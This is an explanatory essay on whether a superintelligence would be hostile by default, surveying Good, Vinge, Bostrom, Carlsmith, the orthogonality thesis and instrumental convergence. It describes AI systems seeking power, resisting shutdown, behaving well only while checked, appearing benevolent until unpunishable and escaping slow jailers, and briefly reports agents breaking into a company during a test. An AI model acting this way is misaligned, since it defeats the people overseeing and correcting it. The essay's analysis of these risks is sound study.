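# Would a Superintelligence Produced by a Singularity Be Hostile?

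## The singularity and the two futures predicted from it

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines that improve machines drive technological change beyond human prediction and control. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that the two had discussed progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Most later writers have tied the idea to a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. A chess program on a phone already beats every grandmaster, but it can only play chess. A superintelligence would have the same kind of lead over the best surgeons, generals and programmers.

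People disagree about whether a singularity will happen, and even those who agree on that disagree about what would happen to humanity if it did.

### From Good to Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), gave the argument that nearly everyone since has started from. It takes up one paragraph of a long paper about the brain, and it runs as follows:

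1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.
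5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each faster than the last. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not appear before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but none of the five steps depends on it.

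The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4, since a machine that designs better than people do might still find only small improvements to its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrowed a condition for the runaway from nuclear physics. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size (Yudkowsky, 2007). If that average, k, is below 1, the first improvement and those that follow from it have a finite total, 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k). The process dies out after doubling the original gain if k is 0.5, or after increasing it tenfold if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until physical limits or some shortage stops it.

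Nearly thirty years after Good, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes to it, including computers, networks that "wake up", links between brains and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. The route mattered less to him than our inability to foresee anything afterwards. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Vinge expected a similar gap between a superhuman mind and us. He also complained that Good had not followed his own argument to its most disturbing consequence, which was that a superintelligent machine would no more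 be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil described a more gradual singularity. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used the word for a period rather than an event, in which growth becomes extremely steep but stays finite. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. No single machine has to start the process. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer can hardly see past, and not to a point where some quantity becomes infinite.

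Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest forms of these versions support each other but their strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends a smooth curve to 2099, he argued, has to deny both that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unpredictable and that progress will jump once machines do the research. Hostility is a concern mainly in Good's version, in which machines improve themselves without human involvement. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected people to merge with their technology until nobody could tell the two apart, which would leave hardly any separate party to be hostile to us.

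### How far the loop has closed

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides Good's loop into three, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop will probably be automated first. It also has the shortest delays, because it needs only a new round of training, whereas producing more chips requires new factories.

In 2026 the software loop is partly visible. Sam Altman of OpenAI declared in July that the singularity had arrived, and the companies' own figures for automated research have climbed quickly. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February; Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research Acceleration*,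 claimed to have an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Neither company describes a loop that sustains itself. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI Just Hit a Milestone on the Road to Self-Improving AI*, reported that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Epoch AI (September 2026), in a data insight on its Capabilities Index, found the best score rising steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. A loop with k above 1 should eventually make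 that rise accelerate, but AI has led a sizeable share of the work for only a few months of that period.

### Goals, and how present systems come by them

Good's condition that the machine be docile concerns its goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. For somebody who swims for pleasure, swimming is a final goal and catching the bus to the pool is an instrumental one. Alignment is the match between a system's goals and the goals its makers intended, and a system is misaligned when the two differ. A similar problem arises when a father who wants his daughter to love reading pays her for each book she finishes, and she meets his terms by choosing the thinnest books on the shelf.

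In much of the early discussion, people assumed that programmers would write an AI system's goals into it. Vinge, for example, considered building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He doubted that this would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and competition would favour the makers of less restricted ones. The leading systems of 2026 are made differently, in roughly three stages.

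In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers used to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. During training, a computer feeds the model real text and calculates a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The computer then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of words. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, and also how liars, villains and saints talk, since all of them are in the text.

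In the second stage, the makers use the same prediction method to train the model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as careful answers to questions. This turns a model that can continue any text into one that usually replies as a helpful assistant would.

The third stage trains the model with reward, a score used to strengthen some behaviour and weaken other behaviour. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Sometimes the score comes from a second model that has learned which of two answers people tend to prefer. For programming or mathematics, it can come from an automatic check, such as running the code's tests.

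The makers choose the texts, the examples and the scoring, but they never write down a final goal. They also cannot reliably identify one by examining the numbers that training produces. If the system has goals, they came from training and may differ from the goals the scoring was meant to encourage.

Good anticipated much of this. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and its instructors to teach it as one teaches a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. In the mechanism he sketched, an artificial synapse would have a small chance of growing one step stronger whenever the machine used it successfully, and a small chance of weakening after long disuse. Modern training calculates the adjustments instead of leaving them to chance, but the outline is similar. Only some of the early arguments were about programs with hand-written goals,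 so they can't all be dismissed on that ground, and each has to be checked separately.

### The hostile forecast and the friendly one

People who predict hostility expect a superintelligence to destroy or displace humans unless its makers take great care over its goals. Few of them expect a robot uprising. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, dismissed machines that resent their low status as science fiction. It thought the danger was that human survival uses up scarce resources. Vinge thought physical extinction was possible but might not be the worst outcome, given the different ways people treat animals. He imagined minds of human ability used as components in larger systems, some of them doing only signal processing.

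The friendly forecast also starts from an ultraintelligent machine. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building one early, and he tried to estimate its value. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more to the world. Good suggested a million times that for the machine, a "megakeynes", but admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. In Vinge's best case, people would become their own successors, and anyone who preferred to stay as they were would be treated benignly. Kurzweil expected us to live as long as we want. This hope requires what Yudkowsky calls friendly AI, an AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity.

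Good had described both futures six years before his better-known paper, in an IBM lecture titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He predicted that after the explosion people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether that led to utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing was therefore to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how to do it.

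In both of the futures described in that passage, the machines decide what happens, and both forecasts depend on their having that power. A program of ordinary ability, whether malicious or benevolent, would not settle the future of a species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made our dependence on such a machine explicit in his book *Superintelligence*. As the Oxford Martin School (2014) summarised it, the fate of many animal species now depends more on us than on the animals, and ours would depend on the machine in the same way, except that we get to make the first move.

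Several considerations are supposed to make so large an advantage plausible. The first is speed. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. The prisoner would get a year of thought for every 32 seconds of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. The second is the ease of copying. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom observed that once one artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing. He also thought the last stage of development, from roughly human ability to superintelligence, might take days rather than years, which would leave little time to correct a mistake. None of this proves that a superintelligence could overpower everyone else. If it could not, the friendly and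 hostile forecasts would both be much weaker, and equally so.

Vinge's view is hard to reconcile with either forecast. If nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity, nobody can foresee extermination or paradise, and Vinge ended by saying that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. Yudkowsky stated the strong form of the claim using the chess computer Deep Blue, saying that to know where it will move, you must play at its level. This is true of the moves, but a beginner playing Deep Blue can still predict the result with great confidence, because the beginner knows the program is designed to win. A forecast about a superintelligence similarly has to reason from its goals and power to an outcome, without predicting the steps in between. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its aim into it themselves, whereas the makers of a trained system have to infer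 its aim from what they rewarded and how the system behaves.

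## What "hostile" and "by default" mean

### Four kinds of hostility

People who call a future machine hostile may mean any of four things. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the harm stop.

Malevolence is wanting others to come to harm as a final goal. A film villain who has already won but stays to watch the hero suffer is malevolent, and nothing the hero offers will help. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a purely malevolent computer kills all of humanity except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

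Two states can go to war over a province without hating each other, simply because both want it. Their soldiers may come to hate each other, but either state would stop fighting if the other gave up the province. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better example of this kind of conflict than of hatred. It kills most of its crew because they are willing to shut it down, which it believes would endanger the mission.

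Indifference means giving no weight to whether others are harmed. For example, builders who pour concrete over an ant nest to make a road have nothing against ants. If the nest had been ten metres further from the road, the ants would have lived, and it would have made no difference to the builders.

A well-meaning agent can cause harm by mistake. A doctor who misreads a chart and prescribes ten times the right dose still wants the patient to get well, and will correct the dose as soon as somebody points out the error.

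Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, distinguished error from misalignment in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He described an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market, as its designers intended, but misjudges a share price. This system has failed without being misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is competent behaviour in pursuit of the wrong goal, like that of an employee who steals from the company.

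Most writers who predict disaster from superintelligence expect it to be indifferent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI's actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", which makes an uncaring machine the opposite of a safe one. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the *If Anyone Builds It* website that supplements a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the idea of a resentful machine, as the Singularity Institute did. It also rejects the idea of a machine that wipes people out without knowing that they would object. The fear is that a system good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant but would not care.

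A test by the philosopher David Thorstad shows more about whether a model knows what an order leaves out than about whether it cares. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) used a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he described as far from the best, whether it would do the same in that position. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against error, since the model understood what the order had left out. It is weaker evidence against indifference, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it controls the laboratories. Thorstad would reply that the model brought in competing aims, such as preventing suffering, without being asked.

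A superintelligence that starts out indifferent to people could also end up fighting them, for as long as they had some power to resist it. People can switch off a machine, and a machine with a goal they oppose has a reason to prevent that. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* gives this as a reason for such a system to destroy humanity. Carlsmith noted that a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident, though hard to clean up, would not.

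### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the standard example of harm without ill will. In this thought experiment, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and its top goal turns out to be making as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

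The harm is total because the goal of making as many paperclips as possible has no limit, so the machine always has a use for one more field or river. Because the goal covers only paperclips, nothing else counts against using them. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", Yudkowsky wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), adding that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The machine's use of people's atoms is probably a smaller part of the problem than its use of the land and energy that keep them alive. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for a few paperclips, while that land and energy could supply a great many more.

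Only the programmers make an error in this story. Correcting the doctor works because the doctor already wants the patient to recover. If somebody told the paperclip maximiser that its makers had wanted only a few boxes of paperclips, it would learn a fact, but its goal would stay the same. Bostrom expected it to resist any attempt to change that goal.

He offered the example to show that a machine's motives need not resemble ours. In the same paragraph he found nothing implausible about a superintelligence that had serving humanity as its top goal and no wish to revolt. So the paperclip maximiser shows at most that a machine could cause total harm without ill will. It isn't evidence about which goals real developers' machines would end up with.

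Bostrom also described a subtler failure, a false utopia, in which the machine creates a world that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. "Hostile" seems an odd word for this, since nobody has to die, though the loss could be as permanent as extinction.

### Three readings of "generic AI algorithms tend toward malevolence"

The forecast of hostility is sometimes shortened to the claim that generic AI algorithms tend toward malevolence. "Malevolence" is too strong a word for what most defenders of the forecast believe, and "generic" can mean at least three things.

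"By default" could mean that the machine's goal is drawn at random from all the goals a machine could have. Very few of those goals would concern people at all, so a goal of hurting people would be rare, as would a goal of helping them. The typical result would be indifference, and the claim that a superintelligence would be hostile by default would be false as stated.

"By default" could refer to using a standard method with vastly more computing power, such as a chess-style search through possible actions or the training behind language models. The result would then depend on the method and what it rewards, not on a random draw, so two methods could produce quite different results.

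"By default" could also mean what happens if developers take no special care. AI Impacts uses the term this way, assuming that nobody takes further special action against existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. It makes this assumption to help people decide whether to act, not because it thinks inaction is likely. A default forecast can therefore be correct even if the disaster never happens, just as a doctor can be right that a recovered patient would have died without treatment.

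It is unclear how much care counts as special. Companies train their models to be helpful partly because few customers would pay for an assistant that ignored them. If this training is ordinary product development, the default already includes a good deal of effort to shape the system's behavior. If it is a safety precaution, the default is a model trained only to continue text, which most customers don't use.

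Evidence for one of these readings may have no bearing on the others. For example, only about one in a thousand of the roughly 11.9 million five-letter strings is an English word, but we can't infer from this how often a competent typist produces a word, because typists don't choose letters at random. A counting argument, which infers from "most possible goals are harmful" that "the goal we get will probably be harmful", has the same problem. Even if 99.99 per cent of possible goals were proven deadly, we could conclude little about trained systems without showing that training resembles a random draw.

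Evidence about trained systems is also limited. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The incident gives some evidence about what one developer got despite taking some precautions, but it doesn't show what proportion of all possible goals are harmful. A well-behaved assistant shows what a training method produces at today's level of ability, but the same method might produce something else in a system far more capable than the people checking it.

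Malevolence is also more plausible under some readings of "by default" than others. A random goal would almost never be spiteful, but a language model could conceivably pick up spite from the many spiteful people in its training text.

### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the case for expecting harm runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence will pursue goals.
2. Its intelligence does not fix which goals it pursues.
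3. Most possible goals omit what people need.
4. Most goals make power useful.
5. A powerful agent that does not care about people will do them great harm.
6. The methods that developers use to build AI do not reliably prevent this.

The conclusion is that, by default, a superintelligence will probably do people great harm.

Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom (2012) presented it in *The Superintelligent Will*, with some caveats, as a thesis about possible minds. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". That makes a disaster possible, but it is likely only if intelligence also doesn't usually bring good values with it, which a thesis about possible minds can't establish.

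Premise 4, the core of instrumental convergence, involves a similar jump. Thorstad separated three claims: that power would help with most goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Premise 5 is about catastrophe, so it depends on the third claim.

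The argument's subject also changes between premises 3 and 6, from all possible goals to the goals that real methods produce. The phrase "not reliably" is weak, since a method that works nine times in ten could still be called unreliable. If building methods worked that well, a harmful superintelligence would be improbable, although a one-in-ten chance of extinction would still be a reason for great alarm.

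### Carlsmith's version and the strength each premise needs

Carlsmith's argument also has six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. He set out to judge how likely it is that, by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they will understand what power over people would do for those plans.
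2. Developers will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
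6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's steps concern what developers could build, what they would want to build and what they might release by mistake. They don't concern the range of possible goals, so they fit the no-special-care reading much better than the random-goal one. They also don't require a full superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) works from closely related claims and lists as a precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could behave well during checks and badly the rest of the time.

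Carlsmith also limited the argument to power-seeking. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. The flaw might do serious harm, but the system does not seek power or resist when people take it off the grid. A safe system also does not have to share all its owner's values. A cleaning robot, for example, does not need political views. A goal may therefore omit most of what people care about, as in premise 3 of the general argument, and still be harmless.

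Carlsmith used rough personal probabilities for six steps to estimate about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He originally gave the first step 65 per cent, so the other five together must come to about 8 per cent, the equivalent of 60 per cent each. Somebody can thus find every step fairly plausible and still end up with a low total. Six such steps would have to average about 89 per cent each to make catastrophe more likely than not, and over 99 per cent each to make it 95 per cent certain. Carlsmith warned that such numbers are subjective and the claims behind them imprecise. A long chain can also make the total too low if people hesitate to call any step nearly certain.

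The same scale applies to the general argument. Each premise has to become stronger as the conclusion does:

| Premise | Closest steps in Carlsmith | If harm is to be possible | If harm is to be likely | If harm is to be nearly certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pursues goals | 1 and 2 | A superintelligence could have goals | Developers will probably build one that does | Every useful design has them |
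| 2. Intelligence does not fix goals | None | High intelligence and bad goals can coexist | Intelligence doesn't usually bring good goals | Intelligence almost never improves goals |
| 3. Goals omit what people need | 3, in part | Some goals do | The goals that training produces probably do | Nearly all goals that training produces do |
| 4. Power is useful | 4 | Some agents would seek it | Most would seek a catastrophic amount | Nearly all would, whatever else they value |
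| 5. Indifference does great harm | 5 and 6 | Such an agent could overpower people | It probably would | People could almost never stop it or come to terms with it |
| 6. Methods do not prevent this | 3 | They sometimes fail | They usually fail | They nearly always fail |

The term "misaligned" is similarly loose. Thorstad pointed out that a system which placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Any complicated system will almost certainly have some misalignment of that size, but this doesn't support a forecast of catastrophe. Such a forecast requires a system that places far too little value on people keeping control of their future, or so much value on something else that it outweighs the loss of that control.

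AI Impacts judged its own three-premise version of the argument suggestive but not watertight. It thought the argument's success depended on how many AI systems have bad goals, how far those goals differ from ours, and how much more capable the systems are than people with the best available tools. It also noted that the argument seems to apply to corporations, which pursue goals of their own and have not ended humanity. Carlsmith answered that corporations are still limited by human abilities and guided, in key ways, by human values. A superintelligence would by definition exceed human abilities, so the comparison depends on how much human values would still guide it.

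## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

A superintelligence might not need human values to guide it if it could work out good values for itself. Many people seem to expect something like this. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found that people who were led to think of an AI as highly intelligent also expected it to be more moral. If that expectation is right, the argument for hostility fails at its second premise, the orthogonality thesis, even if the other five are true.

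### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The thesis is that an agent could in principle exist at nearly every point on the graph. For example, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

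By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The standard model of a rational agent shows why this skill might be separate from goals. The agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and U(o) is the value the agent assigns to it. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities more accurately and searches through more actions, but neither improvement changes U. If somebody replaced U with −U, the agent would use the same predictions and the same search to pursue the opposite goal.

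All this supports a claim about what is possible. Bostrom said in a footnote that he meant logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The forecast of hostility also needs a claim about what is likely, namely that the superintelligences people actually build won't usually have good values. A champion sprinter could be a heavy smoker, but you would bet against it if all you knew about her was that she was a champion sprinter. Intelligence and good values could likewise go together if whatever produces one tends to produce the other.

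The formula also treats P and U as separate. A programmer who writes a planner can keep them in different files. But training a language model adjusts one large set of numbers, and nobody has shown that the model's knowledge and its goals (if it has any) are in different parts of that set.

### Hume, Kant and the power of beliefs

The thesis draws on a much older dispute about what moves people to act. David Hume thought that beliefs never do so without a desire. Two people may know that the bakery is about to close, but only the one who wants bread will hurry. If moral beliefs work like this, a machine could know everything about right and wrong without being moved to act on any of it.

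Immanuel Kant thought that reason could motivate us by itself. Very roughly, he asked whether you could want everybody to act on the same principle as you. Someone who borrows money with a false promise relies on other people believing promises, which they would stop doing if everybody made false ones. The borrower is therefore making an exception for himself that he can't justify, and a fully rational being would see this and refrain.

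The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, applied this dispute to machines. If Hume was right, values are independent of intelligence, and a superintelligence could keep whatever values its makers managed to give it, good or bad. If Kant was right, the makers would have less control over the machine's values, but a more rational machine would have better ones. So a Humean should worry more as a badly designed machine becomes more capable, whereas a Kantian might even welcome the change.

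A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) defended the Humean side by pointing to the variety of possible artificial minds. Superintelligences might grow out of programs for fighting wars, exploiting stock markets or keeping lonely people company, and it would be odd if they all ended up wanting the same things. The post added that any Kantian convergence might apply only to rational agents with conscious goals and plans. A machine could lack these and still be extremely good at getting its way.

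Bostrom also thought that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them, or have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like our beliefs and desires.

Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replied that the man might still be brilliant at planning, which is all that "intelligence" means in the thesis.

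This makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. Kantians can agree that a brilliant planner might lack some part of full rationality and still expect the machines we build to have it, since those machines learn from human reasoning of every kind.

### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might make an agent treat people better. The agent might cooperate because cooperation benefits it, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these was enough, or likely to happen, without deliberate design.

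Cooperating is in your interest when the other party can reward or punish you. A shopkeeper with no conscience will still give the right change if cheated customers would go elsewhere. Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), a report on Joshua Fox's talk about this argument, says that the argument has a limit because people may be unable to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligence. Fox's example was our treatment of animals, particularly horses. A farmer who ploughs with a horse has a reason to feed it, and loses that reason when he buys a tractor.

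Lincoln Cannon objected that the animal rights movement has grown more influential, so people do not simply abandon creatures that can't repay them. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't support the argument from self-interest, because campaigners for horses get nothing from the horses and value their welfare for its own sake.

An agent can benefit from a lasting disposition when others can see its intentions. If everyone can tell that you will cheat them once it becomes profitable, nobody will make a long-term deal with you, so you would do better to become someone who really keeps promises. Bostrom described software agents that deliberately adopt honouring past commitments as a final goal and let others check that they have done so.

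A machine that made such a change while it was weak might keep its promises after it became strong. This depends on the machine needing our cooperation at the time and on our being able to check its goals. Developers can't yet reliably determine a trained model's goals by examining it. If others can see only its behaviour, an agent can get the same deals by appearing benevolent, or by being benevolent only until nobody can punish it.

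People sometimes come to value others for their own sake. A child who first shares her toys to avoid a scolding may later share them because she doesn't want her brother to be sad. The main reason to doubt that a superintelligence would change like this is that changing a goal usually makes the original goal harder to achieve.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, set out the reasoning step by step:

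1. A paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal.
2. To decide, it needs some standard for comparing goals.
3. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
4. A machine that switched to preserving ecosystems would usually make fewer paperclips.
5. So it keeps the goal it has.

He also described an exception, in which a more powerful machine captures the maximiser, reads its goal and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser starts to care about ecosystems instead. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because the deal leaves more paperclips in existence. Häggström noted that this choice may depend on how the maximiser makes decisions, because one theory of rational choice seems to recommend refusing such blackmail. Even when the maximiser agrees,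 it changes its goal because of the threat, not because of moral insight.

The five steps are convincing for an agent with one settled goal. Lincoln Cannon doubted that a superintelligence would have one, because people and even existing programs have competing goals whose influence depends on the situation. Häggström thought human flexibility was largely confusion about what we want. His closest human equivalent to the maximiser's dedication was a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

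That comparison can also count against him, because most people are not addicts, and a system trained on their writing might resemble them more than it resembles a paperclip maximiser. An agent with several half-formed aims has no single standard to apply at step 3. It may revise some aims in light of others, and the result could be better or worse for us. Benevolence is therefore not assured, and Lincoln Cannon agreed with Fox that we should engineer it carefully rather than rely on it to emerge by itself.

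### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and the philosopher Michael Cannon made a more ambitious objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduced the case for existential risk to two premises: that a superintelligence would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought both were true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They therefore held that the argument is invalid, because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between its premises.

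Müller and Cannon argued that using either meaning of intelligence throughout would not repair the argument. Chess programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to reason about facts outside the game, such as its dependence on a power supply or the possibility of bribing its opponent.

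They illustrated this ability by contrasting a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who decides which battles matter and may accept losing one to win the war. If a machine can reason like the general, they asked, why wouldn't it also question whether its goal is worth pursuing?

Müller and Cannon used the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Supporters of the risk argument expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon thought this distinction looked arbitrary.

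Häggström replied that calling a thought "accessible" to a machine can mean either that the machine can consider it or that it would accept it. A superintelligence can certainly consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't accept the claim, because its intelligence helps it see that the claim is false. If "utility" means whatever the machine is trying to maximise, and it is trying to maximise wins at Go, then the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false. The machine could understand why people believe this claim and still reject it.

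On this view the line isn't arbitrary, because every thought that supporters expect the machine to act on would help it win. The example of the general also supports Häggström. She will give up a battle because she wants to win the war, and no amount of strategic skill will make her wonder whether her side ought to win. A real general may well wonder, but only because she also cares about justice or her soldiers' lives.

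So the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" probably fails. A machine could have every ability we have, including the ability to follow a moral argument, and still judge its options by a goal that has nothing to do with morality. But Müller and Cannon did show that the risk argument also has to assume that reflection would leave a superintelligence's goals roughly where they were. This assumption holds by design in AIXI, a theoretical model of intelligence used by Fox and Shulman, because AIXI optimises for a reward function and, as Müller and Cannon pointed out, cannot revise it. Whether it holds for a system that acquired its goals through training is an empirical question.

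Müller and Cannon's conclusion was also less reassuring than it may sound. They accepted that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and denied only that a general superintelligence would be the cause.

### If there are moral truths

"Utility" needn't mean whatever the machine wants. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, just as the Earth was round when people thought it was flat. If moral realists are correct, a superintelligence might discover that killing people is wrong and therefore stop wanting to do it.

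Häggström pointed out that moral realism alone is not enough for this. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to discover the moral truth and be moved to act on it. He called these three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Suppose the true morality were the Ten Commandments, and the Go machine learned that its plan would break several of them. If the third claim were false, the machine could accept this and carry on, because its goal concerns Go, not the commandments.

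Philosophers call that third claim internalism, and it has some appeal. If a man said he knew that kicking dogs was wrong but felt no reluctance to kick one, we might doubt that he meant it. Müller and Cannon asked whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation. But some people seem to know the rules of morality and care nothing for them. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung rejected the objection from realism and internalism. He expected a superintelligence that had acquired harmful final goals to keep them in most cases, however good it was at moral judgement.

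The realist also exposes a gap in Häggström's case. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must never have been just to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He later admitted that this answer was partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which the Tall Order denies.

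Even the full Tall Order would protect people only if morality favoured keeping them. Under hedonistic utilitarianism, what matters is total pleasure minus suffering. Human brains are surely not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure, so if this theory were true, a perfectly moral superintelligence might take us apart to make something that feels more pleasure. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximise pleasure. A machine that follows the true morality is therefore not necessarily a friendly AI, and people would not automatically be safe in Chalmers's Kantian case.

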